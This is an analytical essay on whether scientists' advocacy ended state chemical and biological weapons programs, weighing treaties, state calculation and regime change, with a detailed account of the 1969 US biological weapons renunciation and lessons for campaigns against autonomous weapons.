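# Do scientist-led weapons bans constrain states? The chemical and biological record and military AI

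## What would it mean for scientists to stop a weapon?

International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons outright, and almost every state has joined them. Scientists campaigned for those bans, advised governments that negotiated them, and in some cases pledged never to work on the weapons. Many people in AI research take this history as a model. They expect that open letters, refusals to do military work and a treaty campaign will restrain the military use of AI in the same way.

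In July 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), a call for a ban from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of new technologies. The letter compared AI researchers to chemists and biologists, who, it said, had "broadly supported international agreements that have successfully prohibited chemical and biological weapons". That sentence claims that scientists supported the agreements and that the agreements worked, but the reader has to infer that the agreements came about or worked because scientists supported them.

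Others have been more explicit about cause. In the notes to *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons*, the Future of Life Institute credits one biologist, Matthew Meselson, as "a key force" behind both American ratification of the 1925 ban and the later biological weapons treaty. The institute's co-founder Max Tegmark argued that the bioweapons ban created a stigma strong enough to keep bioterror attacks rare and biotechnology funding almost wholly civilian, "despite treaty cheating" (quoted in Cussins, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, 2017). States discuss autonomous weapons at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, where they decide by consensus. On November 21, 2026, just after a CCW review conference ended with an agreement to keep talking, Tegmark responded that history shows disarmament can succeed even in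 times of deep geopolitical hostility (Future of Life Institute, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026).

### The weapons and the treaties

A biological weapon spreads living organisms, viruses or toxins (poisons that living things make) to kill, harm or incapacitate people, animals or plants. This is roughly the definition that Cross and Carus (2025), two analysts of past weapons programs, use in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*. A chemical weapon harms through the toxicity of a chemical, so toxins belong to both classes.

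An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. The 2015 signatories gave the example of an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet preset criteria, and they excluded cruise missiles and drones whose pilots choose every target. Military AI is a much wider category that includes any AI armed forces use, whether for intelligence, planning, targeting, weapons or other purposes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the ban's best-known advocates, accepts in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that some military uses of AI, such as better detection of surprise attacks, could do good. Other researchers seem to draw a similar line. In the survey behind *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 58% of machine-learning researchers strongly opposed colleagues working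 on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. So even if the campaign succeeded completely, much of military AI would fall outside the ban, whereas the biological and chemical treaties cover a whole class of weapon.

For all of these weapons, a program is an organized state effort to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon for offensive use. Defensive research alone, such as work on vaccines, does not count. Scholars who compile data on programs usually distinguish pursuit, when a state is trying to get a weapon, from possession, when it has a usable stock. Termination is the end of either, whatever the cause.

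The Geneva Protocol of 1925, one of the three treaties that matter most, bans the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare", but it binds its parties only "as between themselves" (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*, 1925). Many parties also reserved a right to retaliate in kind, which in the view of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, helped turn the Protocol into a no-first-use agreement. The Protocol left states free to make and stockpile the weapons, and it has no verification system that would let the parties check on one another.

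The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans its parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful use. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists 189 parties in its *Biological Weapons Convention*. The treaty does not provide for inspections. According to the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons*, a state that suspects another of a violation can only ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council.

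The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans the same range of activities for chemical weapons, as well as their use and any military preparation for use, according to *Fundamental Provisions* from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. Members must destroy their weapons and production plants. They must also submit a declaration within 30 days of joining, according to *Article I* from the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate. Inspectors then check the declarations and supervise the destruction.

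Kelle (2014) observes in *Prohibiting Chemical and Biological Weapons* that the most obvious difference between the two later treaties is verification. Both treaties apply a test of purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine but not to fill a weapon. This test is unavoidable with dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, but it makes cheating hard to detect.

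### Four routes from scientists to the state

A scientist who wants a government to give up a weapon has roughly four options. The most visible is to sway public opinion, in the hope that voters and legislators will press the government. Russell helped launch a petition that some 30,000 people signed, and came up with the idea for *Slaughterbots*, a short film that millions watched. This approach works only if the government cares what its public thinks and the public knows about the weapon, so it can't affect secret programs until someone exposes them.

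Scientists can also influence weapons policy by advising governments from the inside. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) uses the political science term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share beliefs about how their field works and what policy should follow, and whose recognized knowledge gives their advice authority. Nuclear scientists and strategists played this role in the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defenses. Drawing on earlier research, Belfield expects such experts to persuade when the issue is uncertain and prominent, they have access to decision-makers, respected data exist, policy is still at an early or technical stage, and they are more united than their opponents.

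Nothing in that list favors disarmament. Cross and Carus name several scientific advisers who were decisive in starting biological weapons programs, among them Paul Fildes in Britain, Ishi Shiro in Japan and Wouter Basson in South Africa. Such advocates saw that the weapons were possible in theory but usually had only vague ideas of how armed forces would use them. Any account of what scientists did to end these weapons also has to include their role in starting the programs.

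Refusing to work differs from other kinds of pressure because, in principle, it can succeed without persuading anyone in power. If enough of the people who could build a weapon decline, the state goes without it. In 1987 a group of biologists and chemists pledged "not to engage knowingly in research and teaching" that would further chemical or biological warfare agents; *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) reprints the text. Such a pledge expresses a researcher norm, a profession's norm about which work its members should refuse or oppose. Belfield analyzes the AI version using the idea of a veto player, someone whose consent a change requires. Widespread collaboration between American AI organizations and the government on autonomous weapons would need the agreement of the government, managers and employees, so a united workforce could block it.

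That only holds while the workers are hard to replace and mostly agree with one another. Belfield warned in 2020 that a growing supply of trained people could weaken the workers' position. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) still sees AI workers as a political force but reports some evidence that large AI companies now do more military work with less resistance from staff.

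Scientists can also help design treaties and check compliance. In 1992 and 1993 an expert group of BWC members identified 21 measures that might strengthen verification, from monitoring publications to inspecting facilities, according to Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention*. Such work can make a ban workable, but governments still have to want it. More than thirty years later, the BWC has no verification system. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI reports that a working group on strengthening the treaty drafted text in 2025, but procedural deadlock prevented members from adopting its final report.

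### Why programs end

If a program ends after scientists try some of these routes, their advocacy may be the reason, whether they persuaded the leaders, embarrassed them or deprived the program of staff. Or the state may have acted because it had accepted a treaty obligation. A third possibility is state calculation, in which the government weighs a weapon's military utility, cost, risks and political drawbacks. Military utility here means how much the weapon helps a state to fight, deter or coerce, compared with the other weapons it has. Cross and Carus favor this explanation for biological weapons, arguing that states are quite willing to outlaw weapons that seem useless or marginal, especially if doing so improves their diplomatic standing. Sometimes the government makes no such choice, because a foreign army or a change of regime ends the program.

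These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | When programs should end | Which weapons states should give up | What should happen when the weapon is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' advocacy | After campaigns, advice or refusals, and mainly where scientists can speak freely | Those that scientists condemn most | At least some states give it up anyway |
| Treaty obligation | On joining a treaty, or in preparation for joining | Those a treaty covers, while similar weapons outside it survive | Members give it up and non-members keep it |
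| State calculation | When a better weapon, a smaller threat, a tighter budget or a new leader changes the balance | The least useful | The state stays out of the treaty, or joins and cheats |
| Outside force or regime change | At defeat, under occupation, or when the government falls | Whatever the old regime had, often several programs at once | It goes all the same |

Dates are the easiest of these to check, and they occasionally settle whether a treaty made a state stop. Rissanen places the end of the Canadian, French and British biological programs in the 1950s. If that is right, a treaty that opened in 1972 cannot have obliged those governments to stop. More often the dates fit more than one explanation. A state that joins a treaty and destroys its stock in the same year may be keeping a promise, or it may have joined because it had already lost interest in the weapon.

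All four explanations can account for a state giving up a weapon it never much wanted. The effects of advocacy and treaties can be distinguished from state calculation only when a government gives up a weapon its armed forces value without being forced to. The 2015 signatories also mention that most physicists supported the treaties against nuclear weapons in space and against blinding lasers, but both weapons were arguably marginal to what armed forces wanted. Physicists have campaigned against nuclear weapons on the ground since 1945, and the major nuclear powers have kept theirs.

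### The counterfactual problem

When a government gives up a weapon after scientists campaign against it, the sequence does not show that the campaign caused the decision. The campaign made the difference only if the government would otherwise have kept the weapon, and nobody can observe that. A weapon that works badly is easier both to campaign against and to give up, so campaigns and terminations will tend to occur together even if the campaigns achieve nothing. A leader who has already decided may look for scientific advisers who agree, and cite them afterward. People also retell campaigns that were followed by a ban far more often than those that were not. Russell's essay places a letter that American biologists and chemists sent to President Lyndon Johnson in 1966 ahead of Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. The order is correct, but showing that the letter contributed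 would require evidence of why Nixon made his decision.

Records of what leaders thought before and after they heard from scientists would help, as would comparisons between similar states with similar weapons where scientists campaigned in one state and kept quiet in the other. Both kinds of evidence are scarce. Cross and Carus stress that in most cases outsiders do not know precisely why a state began a biological program and have no insight into its later decisions. For example, Mussolini came to support Italy's program, but it is unclear whether he knew about it at the start. Some confident statements about why programs ended probably have less evidence behind them than they appear to.

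The explanations can also work together. Cross and Carus say a government weighs factors including domestic politics, diplomatic relations, the value of alternative weapons and the political consequences of violating norms. A norm is a shared expectation about what is acceptable, and a taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable. Scientists who help build a norm against a weapon therefore give governments another reason to avoid it. They can also expose a secret program, or convince a leader that the weapon is less useful than the generals believe. Russell deliberately appealed to governments' interests, doubting that moral arguments alone would sway the ones that mattered. In 2015, Russell told diplomats that autonomous weapons would end up as cheap weapons of mass destruction and threaten their own countries' security.

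Treaties can also affect a government's decision to end a weapons program, since inspections make cheating riskier and reassure the government that its rivals are disarming too. Ending a program can also build support for a treaty. Rissanen writes that most delegations were cool toward the British draft of the BWC until the American renunciation of biological weapons made them more receptive.

If "state calculation" includes norms, exposure and diplomatic pressure, it explains every voluntary termination of a weapons program, and no evidence could count against it. The explanation is testable only if it means that military utility usually decides whether a state ends a program. Cross and Carus make that claim about biological weapons. They argue that poor utility does more than any taboo to explain why so few states have programs, and they note that the number of programs has not risen even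 as the norms have come under growing challenge. War on the Rocks, a website on defense and foreign policy, has published the opposite argument, that explanations based on utility overlook the power of the taboo.

How much scientists can achieve by changing a government's calculation depends on how close it already is to giving up the weapon. If a leader thinks a weapon is barely worth keeping, a critical report from respected scientists might be enough to end it. It would then be fair to say the scientists stopped the weapon, even though the same report would have done nothing against one the army relied on. Armed forces already use AI and want more of it, so people who expect AI researchers to restrain military AI need a case where a state gave up a weapon it valued because scientists objected.

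## What ended the biological and chemical weapons programs?

Any search for such a case has to start with a list of the programs and how each ended. Governments have never published one, and scholars who have tried to compile one disagree by a factor of about two on how many programs there were.

Cross and Carus estimate that about two dozen countries have organized biological weapons programs since 1900. No more than ten programs were active at once, a peak reached in the late 1970s, just after the BWC took effect. Most employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. The total is necessarily rough. Carus (2017) explains in *A Short History of Biological Warfare* that some of the history is lost because officials destroyed the records, some is in classified files, and some has never been studied by academics.

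In 2014, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Vipin Narang published the first dataset to cover both chemical and biological weapons. They wanted to know whether these weapons serve as a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap substitute for states that can't get nuclear weapons. By their count, 33 states pursued chemical weapons between 1945 and 2000 and 31 possessed them, while 16 pursued biological weapons and 11 possessed them. Many states are in both counts because they pursued a weapon and then got it. In *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, a doctoral dissertation at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, Poor Toulabi (2021) re-examined the same countries, traced the allegations to their origins where possible and added new sources. The revised figures, for 1946 to 2010, are 17 states pursuing chemical weapons and 18 possessing them, and 10 pursuing biological weapons and 6 possessing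 them.

### Why the counts differ so much

Poor Toulabi writes that Horowitz and Narang never define pursuit or possession. Officials and journalists use phrases such as "chemical warfare capability" for anything from a ready stockpile to an ordinary chemical industry that could in theory produce one. Without a definition, very different activities were put in the same category. Afghanistan, for example, counts as pursuing chemical weapons from 1982 to 1994, although the main allegation in the underlying source was that its government let Soviet forces store and use their own chemical weapons. Horowitz and Narang also published no notes on how they weighed conflicting evidence about each country.

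Their choice of sources is a bigger problem. Where sources disagreed, they preferred those from the US government, reasoning that these presumably reflected intelligence. Several entries rest mainly or entirely on a 1993 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. Its staff listed countries that earlier publications had named as suspects and warned that the list was "in no way to be considered authoritative or comprehensive". Those publications were either US government documents or articles repeating them, so a single unverified statement could reach the dataset through several documents that looked independent.

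Many of the chemical programs that supposedly ended when the CWC opened for signature in 1993 may never have existed, so the treaty can't be credited with ending them. Horowitz and Narang list 14 states as ending programs that year. Poor Toulabi finds no good evidence that 11 of them had a program in the postwar period, and moves a twelfth program, Chile's, to the 1970s. The 1993 end date probably reflects the year the congressional list was published. Eight of the 11 doubtful programs run from 1988 to 1993 in the data, but the list gives no years for any country.

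Other American allegations also look doubtful in hindsight. Through the 1990s the United States accused Libya of running a secret biological program, but when Libya opened its sites after a 2003 deal, British and American inspectors found no evidence of one. An American intelligence report on the first half of 2000 stated that Iran held several thousand tons of chemical weapons, but from 2004 the same series of reports stopped mentioning a stockpile.

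Intelligence agencies also miss real programs. Cross and Carus point out that American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet biological program late in the Cold War, and that Western authorities seem to have had no idea how large Japan's was during the Second World War. Only the United States and Egypt have publicly disclosed a biological capability while they had one. A strict standard of evidence like Poor Toulabi's removes false accusations, but it also leaves out any program that stayed hidden, and it yields no verdict on China's biological work. The newer dataset is still better for studying program endings, because each entry comes with notes that readers can check and dispute.

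### A tally of the endings

Poor Toulabi's data show 11 countries with a biological program at some point between 1946 and 2010, counting each country once however often it stopped and started. Seven had ended their programs by 2010:

| Country | Coded end | Reasons on record |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1956 | Budget and defense priorities, a shift to nuclear weapons |
| France | 1967 | Budget and defense priorities, a shift to nuclear weapons |
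| Canada | 1969 | Budget and defense priorities, the American renunciation, fear of bad publicity, growing support for a ban |
| United States | 1972 | Confidence in nuclear weapons, public opinion, the prospect of a ban |
| Rhodesia | 1979 | The approach of majority rule |
| Iraq | 1991 | Defeat in the Gulf War |
| South Africa | 1993 | The approach of majority rule, foreign pressure |

The other four are the Soviet Union (later Russia), Israel, Egypt and North Korea. Some of these cases are uncertain. The case for an Egyptian program rests largely on remarks by two presidents. Nobody outside Egypt seems to know whether the work ever stopped, so the true number of programs that ended could be eight or more.

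Britain, France, Canada and the United States had decided to end their biological programs before the BWC opened for signature in 1972. Poor Toulabi dates the end of the American program to 1972, when the destruction of its stockpile finished, but President Nixon had renounced the weapons in 1969. The Rhodesian and South African programs ended as their regimes were losing power, and Iraq's ended after it lost a war. Poor Toulabi concludes that neither the adoption of the BWC nor its entry into force directly led any state to give up a biological program. South Africa ratified the treaty in 1975 and started a program six years later.

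Treaties appear to have played a larger role in ending chemical weapons programs than biological ones. Of 21 countries with a chemical program in the period, 16 had ended it by 2010. Nine did so before the CWC opened for signature in 1993: Australia (1946), Britain (1957), Canada (1969), Chile (1976), Rhodesia (1979), Myanmar (1990), and Iran, Iraq and Yugoslavia (all 1991). France and South Africa followed in 1993, China, India, South Korea and the United States in 1997, and Libya in 2004. Poor Toulabi links all of these seven later endings except Libya's to joining the CWC. Libya offered to shut down its chemical and nuclear programs in return for sanctions relief and better relations with the West. The other five countries, Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Russia and Syria, were still counted as having programs in 2010.

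The chemical treaty appears to have ended six programs and the biological treaty none, but the chemical count could be anywhere from four to seven, depending on how one classifies South Africa, France and Libya. South Africa joined the CWC while its outgoing white government was dismantling the program for its own reasons. France gave up its chemical weapons in 1988 because it expected to join a treaty, kept a research effort going in case the negotiations failed, and ended that research when it signed in 1993. Libya also joined the CWC, so the end of its program could be credited to the treaty or to foreign pressure.

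The dates are also partly circular. Under Poor Toulabi's rules, possession ends when a state destroys its stockpile on its own, or when it declares the stockpile and places it under international supervision for destruction. New CWC members must declare their weapons almost immediately, so if a state still had weapons when it joined, the rules date the end of possession at or near that point, whatever its reasons for disarming. The United States counts as ending possession in 1997, although it was still destroying its weapons more than twenty years later. China's end date is also 1997, by default, because it declared two former production plants that year and it is unclear when it dismantled them.

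South Korea is better evidence that the treaty had an effect. It declared a past chemical weapons program to the OPCW under a confidentiality agreement, so the organization's documents refer only to "an unnamed state party". A government so anxious to avoid embarrassment probably wouldn't have declared the program without the treaty.

Counting programs also gives Rhodesia's crude effort the same weight as the Soviet one. At its peak the Soviet biological program employed 65,000 people, about 19 times as many as the American program, which was the largest of the seven that ended. More than half of biological programs had ended by 2010, but the dataset lists by far the largest as still running.

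### Why five governments stopped

The case histories are better evidence of motives than the dates are. Britain's biological research in the 1950s could have led to a strategic arsenal, according to Poor Toulabi, but the government chose not to build one as budgets tightened and nuclear weapons took priority. In July 1956 the cabinet also decided to abandon its offensive chemical program, and Britain dumped the remaining stock in the Atlantic around 1957. The cabinet made its decision in secret, so it can't have been trying to win credit with the public or other governments.

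The French biological program faded away. It began in 1948 after a memo from the army's scientific office, but by the mid-1950s it did little more than keep up with the science because the money was going to the atomic bomb. Then French officials learned how much American commanders valued biological weapons, and the government, afraid of falling behind, revived the program in 1961 and 1962. But by the summer of 1964, the Defense Council had ranked a chemical and biological arsenal below programs it considered more essential.

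In practice, France dropped its biological weapons program years before either the BWC or its parliament's ban on the weapons in March 1972. Poor Toulabi reports that from early 1967 the minutes of the working group in charge of the program referred only to chemical matters. In February 1969 the army chief of staff asked for a concept for biological armament and got no reply. France's declaration under the BWC reportedly dates its offensive work from 1946 to 1973, which would make it look as if the treaty ended the program.

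Canada's case is more complicated and reflects poorly on its scientists. They worked on offensive projects with American and British colleagues while successive governments refused to admit it. The refusal annoyed the scientists because it undermined their standing as full partners in the alliance. Canada officially dates the end of its offensive biological research to 1958, but archival work by the historian Donald Avery shows that Canadian scientists took part in the alliance's offensive research throughout the 1960s. As late as December 1968, Canada's military chiefs proposed agreements under which allies would supply the weapons if an enemy used them against NATO. Rissanen dates the end of the Canadian, French and British programs to the 1950s, which therefore seems right only for Britain, though all three still ended before the BWC.

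On December 11, 1969, Pierre Trudeau's cabinet renounced both biological and chemical weapons. Nixon's announcement shortly before weighed heavily in the decision because the two countries' programs were so closely connected. The Canadian government also worried about public opposition, damage to the country's image if its role became known, and being out of step with growing international support for a ban. Norms probably did influence the decision, but the obstacles were modest, since Canada had never planned to hold biological weapons of its own.

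Rhodesia's white minority government set up a small program during the 1970s for use against African nationalist guerrillas. It wound the program down as the country moved toward majority rule. The negotiated end of the war removed the program's purpose, and the outgoing government also wanted to keep it secret from the public and prevent the next government from inheriting it.

Yugoslavia's military turned from defensive to offensive chemical research in about 1976, and by the late 1980s it planned to build up a stockpile between 1990 and 1995. As the federation broke up in 1991, the Serb-dominated command hastily dismantled the main plant and destroyed most, or perhaps all, of the filled weapons. It also shipped the plant's records and vital equipment to Serbia, which suggests that it had not turned against chemical weapons.

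Poor Toulabi does not list scientists' objections among the reasons for any of these five endings, and lists public opinion only for Canada. Britain and France come closest to pure cases of state calculation.

### Comparing combinations of causes

Most of these cases involve more than one cause, which makes them hard to analyze with ordinary statistics. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Drivers of Chemical and Biological Weapons Spread and Reversal*, the dissertation's fifth chapter, instead uses Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA). A researcher using QCA looks for combinations of conditions that go with the end of a program whenever they occur, whereas a statistician would usually estimate how much each factor adds to the chance of an ending across all cases.

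Each case becomes a row in a table, with an entry for every condition, such as whether the country had a rival with chemical weapons. The researcher then compares rows. If one state gives up its weapons during a change of regime while domestic unrest is low, and another does the same while unrest is high, unrest evidently made no difference, so the researcher drops it and keeps the change of regime. Repeating this step leaves the shortest combinations of conditions that fit the cases. A combination is "sufficient" if every case that has it also has the outcome. More than one combination can be sufficient, so the method allows programs to end for different reasons in different places.

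Poor Toulabi's analysis uses ten conditions. Four describe a country's rivals, two concern nuclear weapons, two record the country's position on the CWC and the BWC, and two cover domestic unrest and regime change. None measures public opinion, a weapon's military utility or anything scientists did, so the analysis could not have detected any effect of scientists' campaigns.

In the results, two conditions are each sufficient alone for the end of chemical possession. One is having ratified the CWC, which covers China, India, Libya, South Korea and the United States. The other is regime change, which covers Myanmar, Rhodesia, South Africa and Yugoslavia. More complicated combinations cover Egypt, which ended possession in 1974 and went back to pursuit, and France. Together, these conditions and combinations account for 11 of the 14 endings in the analysis. The other three are Britain in 1957,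 Iran in 1991 and an earlier South African disposal in 1946.

The biological results are more scattered. QCA finds four combinations of conditions for the five cases in which a state stopped pursuing biological weapons, so it mostly redescribes single cases. Rhodesia again fits regime change. Britain and France had nuclear weapons and little domestic unrest, while Canada had a nuclear-armed ally and no nuclear-armed rival. The fourth combination, high unrest and no nuclear-armed rival, covers Iraq, which abandoned its first attempt in 1978. Poor Toulabi admits that this combination makes little sense by itself, because Iraq stopped after poor management and a lack of progress.

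The analysis includes only two cases of a state giving up biological weapons, the United States and South Africa, and every combination of conditions for them includes having joined the BWC. This conflicts with the dissertation's other finding, that the treaty directly ended no program. The second finding is more believable, because Nixon acted before there was a treaty to sign and South Africa ratified it long before its program began. Poor Toulabi raises both problems.

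The coding rule already ties the end of possession to joining the treaty, and the choice of cases further weakens the CWC result. The analysis includes only moments when a state started or ended a weapons activity. All known acquisitions of chemical weapons happened before the CWC existed, so ratification could only coincide with an ending. A state that joined and kept its weapons would not appear. Russia joined in 1997, and the dataset lists it as possessing chemical weapons through 2010.

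The method also leaves a lot of room for chance. For chemical possession, Poor Toulabi shortlisted eight conditions and used five at a time, which gives 56 possible sets, and then kept models that fitted well and agreed with the case histories. Even if every condition were a simple yes or no, five could combine in 32 ways, and there are only 14 endings to explain. The list of cases also omits Iraq's endings of 1991, the clearest example of outside force. The regime-change result seems more reliable than the treaty result, since the histories of Rhodesia, South Africa and Yugoslavia support it independently.

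If the CWC really did end several chemical programs, scientists may still deserve some credit for those endings through their role in the treaty. Poor Toulabi describes the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, as instrumental in establishing both the BWC and the CWC. Pugwash had been convening experts on chemical and biological weapons since 1959. But the claim that Pugwash was instrumental comes from a short historical introduction by an author who has been active in Pugwash, and the data provide no test of it.

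### Programs that never began

A tally of endings leaves out states that considered a program and decided against it. Between the early 1960s and the early 1970s, Britain's defense establishment reconsidered acquiring chemical weapons, but the government never went ahead. If a norm against the weapons made the difference, it achieved as much as one that ended a working program. The dataset, however, still lists Britain only as a country whose program ended in 1957. Most of the states with no entry probably never wanted the weapons, but the data do not distinguish them from states that considered acquiring them and decided not to.

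The dates when programs started offer a little evidence. Poor Toulabi lists seven new attempts to get biological weapons after 1946, and four of them began after the BWC opened for signature: Iraq in 1974 and 1985, Rhodesia in 1976 and South Africa in 1981. So the treaty did not immediately stop new programs. But the dataset lists no new attempts after 1985, and no new state has taken up chemical weapons since the 1980s.

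Poor Toulabi thinks it plausible that the BWC codified a norm against possession, which may have kept other states from starting programs. The low military utility that Cross and Carus emphasize, or the end of the Cold War, would also fit the timing. Records from governments that could have started a program but chose not to would help distinguish between these explanations. Such records are probably even scarcer than those of real programs, because a state that never built anything has nothing to declare or destroy.

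## Why did the United States give up biological weapons in 1969?

The American biological weapons program is the best candidate for one that scientists ended. It was the largest of the seven biological programs known to have stopped, and scientists had campaigned against it in public and advised on it in secret. Many of the government's papers on the decision are now public, so historians can check who argued for what and when, which is impossible for most other programs.

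On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons unconditionally, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense. He also renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons, though not their possession. He promised to ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had not joined in more than forty years. In February 1970 he gave up toxin weapons as well.

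### The scientists' campaign

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist known for an experiment on how DNA copies itself, spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which President Kennedy had recently created. The agency asked him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about the subject, so he asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson recalled touring Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research center in Maryland, and asking an officer why the Army made anthrax. The officer said it would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs.

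Meselson thought the United States should give up biological weapons because they were cheap. Most countries, unlike the United States, could not afford nuclear weapons, so a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help them. He thought this argument was irrefutable and that he only had to get it to the president.

This took six years. The agency filed Meselson's first report away. He had hoped its secret information would give it authority, but came to think the secrecy had only kept people from reading it, according to *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, a book chapter written around 1973. The agency's director suggested that the White House national security staff take up the question, but they replied that they were too busy. For the next few years Meselson worked mostly through official channels and the Pugwash meetings. He worried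 that publicity about the American program would make other countries want one.

By 1966 Meselson had changed his mind. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam on a massive scale, and American officers were describing chemical and biological weapons as the weapons of the future. Ten years earlier, the Army had removed from its field manual the rule that such weapons be used only in retaliation. Meselson and a Harvard colleague, the biochemist John Edsall, drafted a letter to President Johnson and began collecting signatures. Their appeal to colleagues listed the physicists Felix Bloch and Freeman Dyson among the first signers (Edsall and Meselson, 1966). Meselson and Edsall had approached political moderates first because they expected that more liberal scientists would then sign without much persuasion.

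The petition's organizers announced the first 22 signers, seven of them Nobel laureates, in September 1966. About 5,000 scientists had signed by February 14, 1967, when the organizers delivered the petition to the White House. The signers called for a top-level review of policy on chemical and biological weapons, an end to the use of chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam, and a return to the rule against using chemical or biological weapons first. They did not ask the United States to give up its biological stockpile.

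Johnson seems to have ignored the petition. The Pentagon later began its own review but abandoned it. The petition is cited as an example of scientists restraining a state only because of what happened afterward.

### Scandals about a different weapon

On March 13, 1968, nerve gas from an Army test drifted off the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Within three days more than 6,000 sheep were dead, some of them as far as 45 miles away. The Army at first denied having carried out any tests, then admitted the facts bit by bit over the next 14 months and eventually paid nearly a million dollars in damages. The 1973 chapter on Meselson, which is very sympathetic to the campaign, concedes that this blunder drew more attention to the issue than the scientists could have hoped to draw by themselves.

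More embarrassments followed. NBC and CBS broadcast documentaries on the weapons in February 1969. The public learned that the Army had been dumping old chemical weapons at sea, and that it planned to send a very large shipment of nerve gas bombs across the country. That summer an accident on Okinawa revealed that the United States kept nerve gas at bases around the world. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to cut all $16 million the administration wanted for research on offensive chemical and biological weapons, and in August the Senate added restrictions on open-air testing.

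According to Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, scientists contributed to this controversy by drawing attention to the moral issues raised by weapons research, and several scientific societies came out against the weapons. Journalists also wrote better-informed and more critical articles from about 1967, around the time of the petition.

But the sheep, the dumping, the rail shipments, the Okinawa accident and the complaints about Vietnam all involved chemical weapons. If public anger had determined which weapon the United States gave up, Nixon should have abandoned chemical weapons and might have kept the biological ones, which had caused no comparable scandal. The *United States Biological Overview* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says the scandals affected the biological program because people saw the two programs as closely linked. The scandals can therefore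 explain why the government looked at both kinds of weapon in 1969, but not why it treated them so differently.

### The policy review

The Pentagon requested the review. On April 30, 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recommending that the National Security Council (NSC) study the weapons immediately. A note to Kissinger (1969), in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, quotes Laird's concern about the structure of the programs, national policy and "our public posture". Laird expected criticism to grow and wanted the administration to be ready for it.

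By coincidence, Meselson testified about the weapons to a closed session of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the same day. Kissinger ordered the review, known as NSSM 59, on May 28, and the testimony did not become public until June. Early accounts, written before the documents were public, say Nixon ordered the review in June in response to growing interest in Congress. Laird was certainly reacting to the political mood that scientists had helped create, but there is no sign that any scientist asked him to act.

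Nixon could also change the policy more easily than Johnson could have. The programs had expanded under Kennedy and Johnson, when annual spending on chemical and biological weapons more than tripled, to $300 million by 1964. As a Republican, Nixon could change course without admitting a mistake.

The main scientific contribution to the review came from a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists who advised the White House. According to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009), the panel included Meselson, the physicist Richard Garwin, and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty, who had got Meselson his job at the arms control agency. According to the 1973 chapter, Meselson took no direct part in the review. Tucker and Mahan give him a more important role, and their account is more likely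 to be right because they had access to records that were secret in 1973.

The panel finished its study over the summer and recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy its stockpile and never build another. On October 22 Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, endorsed these recommendations in a memo to Kissinger. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, describes the memo, in which DuBridge also urged Nixon to publicize the decision widely because earlier inconsistency had left "a large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". Nixon's decision closely followed the panel's advice.

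Meselson had other ways to reach the White House. He and Kissinger had worked in neighboring buildings at Harvard and often ate lunch in the same place. After Nixon's election they ran into each other at Boston's airport, and Kissinger asked him what to do about "your thing". Meselson offered to write some papers. On July 25, 1969, he and Doty chaired a conference of 29 scientists, lawyers and arms control experts. The participants included Michael Guhin, the NSC staff member who wrote many of Kissinger's briefings on the subject.

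Slater, the president of the Salk Institute, which had cosponsored the conference, sent Kissinger a summary of the discussion (Slater 1969). The participants thought that biological weapons added nothing to the American nuclear deterrent. They were interested in a former UN ambassador's proposal that the United States unilaterally ban its biological weapons and reserve the right to respond to a biological attack by other means. But they accepted that a limited stock of lethal chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable while the Soviet Union had one. Kissinger replied politely that the government's study was well under way and would take their suggestions into account.

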